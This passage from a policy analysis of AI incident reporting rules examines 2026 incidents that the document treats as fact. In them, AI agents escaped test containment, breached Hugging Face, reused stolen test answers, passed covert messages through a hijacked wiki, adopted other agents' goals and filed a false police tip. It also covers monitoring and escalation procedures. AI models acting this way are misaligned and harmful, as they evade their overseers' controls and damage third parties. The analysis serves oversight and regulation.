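| Who can complete it | Anyone with knowledge of the incident | The provider |
| Events covered | Hazards and incidents of any severity | Serious incidents |
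| Main use | Comparing incidents and finding patterns | Letting an authority act on one incident |

The Commission and the OECD both ask what happened, when, to whom and with which system. The Commission needs more precise dates, because deadlines depend on them. It also needs the provider's account of causes and corrective measures, which an outside reporter can rarely supply. The OECD collects more about the setting, such as the industry in which the system operated. This would help a researcher see that similar failures were occurring in hospitals and insurance companies, but it would be of little use to an authority that has seven days to decide whether to order a recall. The Commission's separate template for general-purpose models differs even more from the OECD's, because it requires evidence of the model's involvement and any recommendation the company has for the authorities.

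At the OECD's request, ISO and its partner organisation IEC are turning the framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. The original ISO/IEC proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, limited the standard to incidents "that have occurred". The working draft is broader. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Michael Garris, who edits the standard, quotes a definition covering events that "can result in harm", and a note to the definition expressly includes near misses. Garris reports that the list has grown to 36 elements and that the drafters intend to keep it compatible with the OECD's version. They have also compared it with reporting schemes for medical devices, consumer products and software vulnerabilities, and with the EU AI Act and California's law.

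Including near misses could matter a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A common format would at least let companies that do record near misses compare their records.

ISO/IEC 25870 will provide a standard format for reporting AI incidents, but it can't make anyone use it. Garris says the standard will not cover when someone should report an incident, who is responsible for reporting it, or who should receive the report. Its target publication date is October 2027, and ISO/IEC's page for *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still lists it as a working draft.

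### European standards for the AI Act

At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the AI Act. Two of these standards relate to incidents.

The first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), known as prEN ISO/IEC 24970, defines common capabilities for logging events in AI systems and a shared structure for the information. The draft went out for comment in November 2025, and publication is planned for 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties start. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international version of the same text, has reached the final draft stage. Companies designing systems now would be wise to work from the draft, because adding logs to a finished product is expensive and can't recover events the product never recorded.

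The second, prEN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, so it is the natural place for detail on internal escalation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground, but it was written before the Act was final and focuses more on an organisation's own objectives than on the safety of a particular product.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way to make such requirements binding is a contract. A hospital that buys an AI triage tool can require the vendor to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to report any dangerous error within 24 hours. If the vendor waits ten days, it has broken the contract even if the law allows ten days, and the hospital can terminate the contract or claim damages. However, a patient usually can't enforce the contract, and a regulator may never hear of the breach.

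Procurement has the same effect on a larger scale. When a government or a large company requires all its suppliers to meet a standard, a firm that refuses loses much of its market. Japan's guideline on government use of generative AI works this way. Certification makes such requirements easy to check, because the buyer can ask for a certificate instead of sending its own inspectors. But buyers may rely on the certificate alone and never ask how the supplier handled its last incident.

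Some American states give companies a legal reason to follow a standard. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence and named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Neither law makes the standards compulsory.

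California's approach is potentially stricter because it penalises large frontier developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Those frameworks must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer might promise in its framework to follow the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, including the one on notifying the government. If it then failed to notify the government of a control incident, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the broken promise, even though the incident fell outside California's four reportable categories.

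Courts and regulators can also use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs who assess a company's diligence. This is a law firm's prediction about a draft, but it is plausible. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records and the company had no way to switch it off, the company would have difficulty explaining why it had ignored free government guidance on shutting agents down. A company that falsely advertises that it follows a standard may also be deceiving its customers under consumer protection law.

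Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system or model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that its method meets those requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act.

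The presumption can cover the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging under Article 12. It can also cover the duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, so a future standard could define "without undue delay" in Article 55. It doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. A provider of recruitment software that follows the logging standard will therefore be presumed to meet the logging requirement, but the presumption won't help it justify taking 20 days to report an incident.

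## Were the AI incidents of 2026 reportable, and how were they reported?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI models had acted outside their test environments and entered or altered other organisations' systems. Few of these incidents clearly triggered a reporting duty. The companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when, and some of the people affected heard weeks late.

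| Incident | When it happened | First known notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 10 July | European Commission, apparently by 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Two months in the spring | European Commission, by 7 September, though accounts conflict | Outside researchers first; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
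| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | Australian government, a month after OpenAI found out | September |
| Outside organisations entered during security tests (Anthropic) | Before 30 July for the first three | European Commission, before the first publication | 30 July to 9 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Philadelphia police, about two months later | 9 October |
| Three companies entered during a test (Google) | Around late July | Unclear | 18 September |

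Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so a company may have told it about an incident earlier than the table suggests.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of the dates for the July breach come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that agents have internet access they should not have and are exchanging messages |
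| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage in an internal system |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI, which has by now notified Hugging Face, announces its involvement |
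| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Hugging Face found the breach itself and announced it three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face and the public within about a day, faster than any of the AI laws would have required.

The main delay came before the incident of 5 July. According to OpenAI, a team had seen some of the agents' message exchange in May, but the leaders who handled the incident did not know about it or understand its significance. Those weeks would probably not count towards most reporting deadlines. A regulator could argue that the company knew whatever its team knew, but in May the team had seen a failure of containment, and the breach of Hugging Face did not happen until more than a month later.

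On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished its review but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published this full account 36 days after the first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published an independent investigation the same day.

### Did California's law require a report?

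Only California's law was in force in July. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the same analysis would apply to a similar breach there from 2027.

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out because they require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, has several elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

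| Element | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may have used every available means without hiding anything |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | OpenAI says the models circumvented controls meant to isolate them | Their goal was to pass the test, and getting past the controls was only a means |
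| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" | Nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited |

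Arnold and Llerena say the breach arguably fell outside the definition. They accept that it may have met some of the elements but doubt that it met all of them, and they consider the last one the hardest to meet. Greater hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this breach was far from a disaster on the scale the law describes.

In August, OpenAI wrote that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" if they lack proper safeguards. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists evading the developer's control and committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's models had just done both, though the harm was smaller than the definition requires. But the legal test is whether an incident demonstrates a greater *risk* of harm on that scale, so the small amount of actual damage doesn't settle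 whether these incidents were reportable.

This reply is fairly strong on risk, though a lawyer for OpenAI could say that "warning shot" described the direction of the whole industry and was not an assessment of one model. The reply is weaker on deception, which looks like the harder element to prove on the August facts. OpenAI identified four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. Cheating on a test can involve deceiving whoever marks it, but it's less clear that a model deceives its developer when it gets past a technical barrier, any more than a burglar deceives a homeowner by picking the lock.

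Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular. Officials want reports to find out whether an incident involved deception or showed a new risk, yet the duty to report exists only if it did. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to publish its findings in this case, even with outside help, although a developer has the logs and could arguably judge this long before anyone else. New York and Illinois will reduce the problem by starting the clock when a developer has a reasonable belief, but that belief must still concern the same elements.

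The circularity also makes the deadline uncertain. If OpenAI "discovered" a critical safety incident when it connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. If it discovered one only when its investigation showed an increased risk, and that happened as late as 26 August, the report was due by 10 September.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report with California, because such reports are confidential. A report could also have left out whether similar incidents had given OpenAI an earlier warning, one of the questions Arnold and Llerena raise. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed in August that it had received such a warning.

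### Did EU law require a report?

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta consider this unclear, and the title of Hennis's article on the filing suggests that OpenAI may not have owed a report. The disagreement concerns both the models and the harm.

The model that drove most of the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI could argue that the Act's exclusion for research models exempts it from the reporting duty. Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

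A better answer to the objection is that at least part of the breach, although the smaller part, probably involved a model that the Act covers. According to OpenAI, agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated part of the intrusion and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased, so GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market, and the Code of Practice treats a version with fewer safeguards as the same model.

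It is harder to find one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident:

- Death or harm to health: nobody was hurt.
- Critical infrastructure: many AI developers rely on Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the disruption was irreversible.
- Property or the environment: Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the cost would have to amount to serious harm to property.
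- Fundamental rights: the agents obtained "limited private data", in OpenAI's words. If this included personal data about people in the EU, the access may have breached data protection law.

The breach most plausibly counts as reportable under the fundamental rights category, because the Act sets no severity threshold for that harm. But "private" data isn't always personal, and the copied test data may have contained no information about people. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, says that no customer data was stolen. The monitor classifies the breach as an AI incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. That classification doesn't represent the OECD's official view, and the OECD's definition doesn't require a disruption to be irreversible.

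The case for reporting is much stronger under the Code of Practice. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack that gave agents wide access to another company's servers very likely qualifies. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, the initial report was due by 25 July. If they began with the alert on 19 July, it was due by 24 July. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has also said, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

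The best reply to Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is therefore that OpenAI had agreed to report such a breach, but the Act itself may not have required it. This reply depends on the stricter reading of the Act's list of harms, which seems legally sounder.

Bastians and Herbosch also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Most leading developers have signed the Code, but a company can leave it or never sign it. Since August the AI Office can demand information even if a company reports nothing, but it can ask about an incident only if it suspects that one has happened. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, asks the Commission to clarify how it treats serious incidents that happen before a model reaches the market. It notes that independent aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft.

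Older laws mostly require the victim to report. If the breach exposed personal data of Hugging Face's users in the EU, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. The company could have described the attack but not the model behind it, because OpenAI had not yet linked the two.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". If so, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, within the Code's five days. But the notice may not have been a formal report, and neither side has published the text, so it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted that Article 55 required it to report, was following the Code, or was being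 cautious.

The German wiki is a harder case. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the incident happened in the spring and that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

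Nobody stole anything from the wiki, and no measurable harm has come to light. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. That seems right. If anyone could edit the wiki, the agents may not have broken into it. The owner might claim damage to property, but thousands of unwanted posts on a disused site would hardly count as serious harm. The incident probably wouldn't meet California's definition either. Agents that pass messages through an outside website might be evading their developer's monitoring, but it would be hard to show that this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

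Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to PYMNTS, which relays a Reuters story, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but did not say when OpenAI had filed it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to rely on the same comments by a Commission spokesperson, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Reuters version is probably more reliable, because he also described what the Commission was doing "beyond the incident report", though he might conceivably have meant the report on Hugging Face.

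The missing filing date matters because compliance with both the Act and the Code depends on when a report arrives. If OpenAI's leaders knew of the wiki incident by mid-August and the company filed in September, even the Code's longest deadline, 15 days, could have passed. Missing that deadline would breach the Code only if the incident was reportable.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report a third incident. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. The Act's definition of the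 term makes a narrow interpretation easy to defend.

### Late notices and a general inbox

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government. It then sent an email to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report such a breach, so OpenAI had no legal deadline to meet or designated authority to notify.

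A reporting law could fix the second problem fairly easily by naming an office and publishing its address. The delay had a different cause, which was that OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation. It later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings. The EU's rules help avoid such delays by allowing an incomplete first report. An official who learns on the second day that an outsider may have entered a government system can check the logs and change the passwords, even if nobody yet knows why it happened.

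If the Medicare breach was serious enough, the Code might have required a report to the AI Office within five days, since the Code does not expressly limit the duty to harm inside the EU. But that report would have been of little immediate use to Australian officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. Without one, the Australian government would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach.

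Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by an outside laboratory (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The Code's five-day reporting period would start when Google became aware of its model's involvement. If the laboratory noticed first and took three weeks to tell Google, Google could say that it had only just found out. The Code sets no deadline for a testing laboratory to inform the developer, so a developer that uses outside testers would be wise to put one in the contract. Google may also have told the AI Office, or the three companies, well before it told the public. The two-month wait for public disclosure therefore doesn't establish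 whether Google missed a legal deadline.

Google said the model had treated its actions as part of the test. If so, California's law would almost certainly not apply, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes Anthropic's first disclosure, that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that its models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. If that is correct, the four cases fall outside California's category for deceptive models. In the EU, the analysis is much the same as for Hugging Face, since Anthropic has also signed the Code.

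On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

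None of the AI laws clearly required a report of the false tip. It injured nobody, disrupted no infrastructure and did not deceive Anthropic about its own controls. It might have been more serious if it had named a real person and a detective had believed it. The police needed to learn that the tip came from a machine within hours, before anyone could spend time on it, so a 15-day deadline for telling a regulator would not have helped them much. Existing AI laws focus on informing the authorities that oversee developers, and far less on the people affected by an incident.

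### Companies as judges of their own incidents

In each of these cases, the company decided first whether the event was serious, and the answer often depended on facts only it had. Internal logs are needed to establish whether a model hid its actions, whether a team understood a warning in May, and whether an agent's use of a software registry was harmless. Even a company acting in good faith can misjudge these questions, because it may find the innocent explanation easier to believe.

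Outsiders played a large part in bringing the incidents to light:

| Incident | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, which detected and announced the breach before OpenAI knew of it |
| German wiki | Independent researchers |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers |
| Gemini | A newspaper, whose questions prompted Google's disclosure |

These are the cases that became public, so they are weak evidence of how many incidents companies detect and report quietly. They show that a company's own monitoring can miss a serious event. The Next Web makes a similar point about the wiki, that a reporting duty fails if it depends on the provider noticing the incident and the provider doesn't.

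Independent review can correct some of this. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face breach, but the investigation was voluntary and came after the breach was public. cep observes that everything known about the breach depends on two companies being willing to disclose technical details, and calls this a weak foundation for a security regime. In November an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

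### Has the Commission opened an investigation?

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it was reportedly preparing to. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, writes that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

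The spokesperson's statement in December indicates that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, though some earlier accounts say that an investigation had already begun. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, says that the EU "is investigating" both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats this, and Fischer and Presta, who also cite Euronews, write that the AI Office "opened an investigation". The step that Euronews described was a request for information, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) makes clear. A regulator that sends a company detailed questions is investigating it in the everyday sense, but formal proceedings are a separate legal step.

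In late July, before it had enforcement powers, the Commission was in informal contact with both companies. In August it sent its first formal requests to selected developers, asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the recipients and sent no requests to some developers it had already been in close dialogue with.

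The October requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's model had entered. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Since the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, it evidently did not think the reports it had received gave a complete answer.

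Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the July incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A formal investigation might focus on that rather than on late reporting, because both companies apparently told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public. Legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research, since both incidents happened during testing. The Commission would therefore have to address the research exemption even if it never accused either company of missing a deadline.

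The RubyGems incident would be a better test of the reporting duty because the Commission has confirmed that it received no formal report. To treat the lack of a report as a violation, the Commission would have to show that the incident was serious, which depends on whether the researchers or OpenAI are right about what the agents did.

A company could also argue that it can't be fined for something it did in July 2026, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes. That argument would be much weaker if the company knew about an incident in July and still hadn't reported it in September.

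## How does an organisation's internal escalation compare with what the rules demand?

Most reporting laws set a deadline for notifying an authority but leave companies to decide how news of an incident reaches the person who files the report. Companies usually design their internal procedures to restore service, so they grade incidents by how many customers are affected, whereas legal reporting duties depend on the kind of harm. A company can therefore follow its own procedure fully and still miss a legal deadline.

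### What developers publish about their procedures

For an appendix to their paper, Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Only Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI clearly described how employees can escalate a concern or blow the whistle. Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA did not mention this.

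Companies vary a good deal in how much detail they give about internal escalation. Amazon describes security centres that operate around the clock and set pathways for escalating AI safety incidents. Microsoft plans to add crisis managers, forensic investigators and communications managers. Anthropic gives employees three main channels, one of them anonymous. OpenAI's framework cited an incident response plan but gave no operational details.

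None of the survey's eleven summaries mentions who decides whether an incident must be reported to a regulator. However, the survey covers only what companies publish, and some may have thorough procedures that they keep private.

### How incidents come to light

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's own records to find that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that involved services such as Azure OpenAI, including only those that engineers had already mitigated or resolved. It compared them with the same number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services.

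| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in units that hide the real figures | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" includes Microsoft's engineers and customers. Chen and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to the services' immaturity, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Many monitors were also adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. A monitor that counts failed requests can detect when a server stops responding, but not when a model gives a fluent but wrong answer.

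The study covers one company and ends in early 2024, so the share may well have changed since. Its incidents are also mostly technical faults. Among the high-severity cases that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance and only 14.5% involved bad output.

Reports from people also take longer to reach the right team. Monitors sent 90.7% of incidents to the correct team at the first attempt, partly because their alerts name the failing service. Of the generative AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to move to another team. Engineers took longer to mitigate incidents that people reported.

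### A working procedure, step by step

A complete procedure covers every step from the first alert to the review after the incident. The severity levels below are an example for a company that develops and runs a large model.

| Level | Example | Who joins, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks out of its test environment, or its output puts someone in immediate danger | On-call engineer, security and safety leads, on-call lawyer and an executive, at once and at any hour |
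| 2 | A user suffers serious harm, or a model hides its actions from the company | On-call engineer, safety lead and on-call lawyer, within an hour and at any hour |
| 3 | A model gives many wrong answers, with no known harm | Product and safety teams, the next working day |
| 4 | A near miss or a strange output | Product team logs it, and the safety team reviews the log every week |

Detection works best if somebody is always watching a single queue fed by every source, including monitors, support staff, customers, outside researchers, news reports and the anonymous employee channel. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set a target for the average time to detection and decide in advance what happens if they miss it, such as an external audit. They also warn that filters meant to spare staff from too many alerts must never hide severe ones or new kinds of anomaly.

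During triage, the person on duty checks whether the alert is real and assigns a level. If two levels seem possible, it is safer to choose the higher one and lower it later. They should also record who learned what and when, because legal deadlines may depend on it.

The person on duty needs the authority to stop a model without asking anyone. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach. The breach began about two weeks later. Stopping a test loses some computing time, but stopping a hospital's triage tool could harm patients, so a product like that also needs a fallback that staff have practised using.

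Restarting a test should require approval from more people than stopping it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after taking a compromised server offline, and its agents were back on the public internet on 8 July. A safety lead outside the team that runs the tests could have asked whether anyone understood how the agents had got out the first time.

A lawyer or compliance officer then uses a list of legal triggers to decide whether the incident is reportable. They should record their reasons even when the answer is no, and review the decision if new facts emerge. A one-line note such as "not serious" will be of little help if a regulator asks about the decision a year later.

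Before anyone repairs the system, engineers should copy the logs, settings and exact model version. They should also leave monitoring tools running. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft guidance lists disabling these tools as a change that could make later analysis unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues add that the logs should show any tampering and record who has opened them. If harm is continuing, stopping the system comes first.

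The review afterwards should begin with the cause, because a service can recover before anyone knows why it failed. A company that closes the incident at that point may never find the fault. In the Microsoft study, code bugs caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6% of the incidents. Engineers more often rolled back a recent change (15.2%) or improvised (22.4%), and 19.7% of the incidents cleared up without intervention.

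The incident file should stay open until reviewers have identified a cause or recorded that they couldn't find one. Each corrective action needs a named owner and a due date, and someone else should check a few months later that it worked. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice can reuse much of this record in its final report to the AI Office.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

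After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed how it detects and escalates misbehaviour by its models. According to its August account, OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring) in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears.

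The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI used what it learned from its own investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

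OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The OpenAI technical report says that the protocol will define:

- which behaviours require escalation, and the response at each severity level
- how staff triage and escalate an alert or an employee's concern
- which teams must take part
- who makes the main decisions, such as pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart

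Much of this was still a plan in August. The examples of decisions include notifying affected parties but not whether to report to an authority, which is the decision a legal deadline depends on. OpenAI may cover that decision elsewhere.

In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This containment measure should prevent many incidents of the kind the company disclosed in 2026, but it doesn't affect how quickly news of an incident reaches the people who must act on it.

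### Where internal procedures and the law diverge

The table brings together the main reporting regimes. All are laws except the Code of Practice, which applies only to companies that sign it.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock starts | First report due | Recipient | Later documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (very probably no practical effect before December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Complete report if the first was incomplete |
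| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Not stated | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Information on possible corrective measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Same as Article 55, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as Article 55 | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
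| California | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | None required |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | State agencies, and in Illinois also the Attorney General | New York's new office may require more |
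| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Internal record of every breach |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Awareness | 24 hours | National response team or authority | Notification at 72 hours; final report a month later |
| DORA | Major IT incident at a financial company | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | Update within 72 hours; final report a month after that |
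| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaw or severe security incident in a digital product | Awareness | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA | Notification at 72 hours; final report |

None of these triggers matches an ordinary severity scale. At Microsoft, for example, severity reflects the impact on customers, and a high-severity incident typically disrupts service for many of them. A scale like that would produce some odd results:

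| Event | Severity by business impact | Possible reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is down worldwide for three hours | Very high | None under AI law; NIS2 if the company counts as a cloud provider |
| One user dies after following a model's medical advice | Low, because there is only one complaint | 10 days under the Code |
| An unreleased model switches off a monitor and hides it | Low, because no customer is affected | Perhaps 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California |
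| A tester finds a data leak before launch | Low | None |

Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because engineers left them open. A death reported in a single complaint could be graded low and delayed in the same way. Companies can avoid this by separately checking whether each incident, whatever its severity level, might involve a harm listed in the law, and sending any that might to the on-call lawyer the same day.

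Internal logs are also much broader than most reporting duties, because a good log includes near misses, which the AI laws mostly leave out. If a near miss leads a signatory to update its Model Report, the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires it to give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. A log of near misses could become evidence that the company ignored warnings, but without a log the company will have trouble noticing when the same fault recurs.

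A legal deadline can also start before anyone knows the cause of a fault. Engineers want to understand a fault before they escalate it, and with generative AI, finding the cause can take a long time. Chen and colleagues give the example of unexpected output, which may come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or misuse.

It is safer to count the Article 73 deadlines from awareness of the incident, as the article's wording does (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). Taylor Wessing (2025) instead describes them as starting once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

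A first report can be incomplete, so reporters don't have to wait until they know the cause before filing. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

### Seventy-two hours from a Friday night

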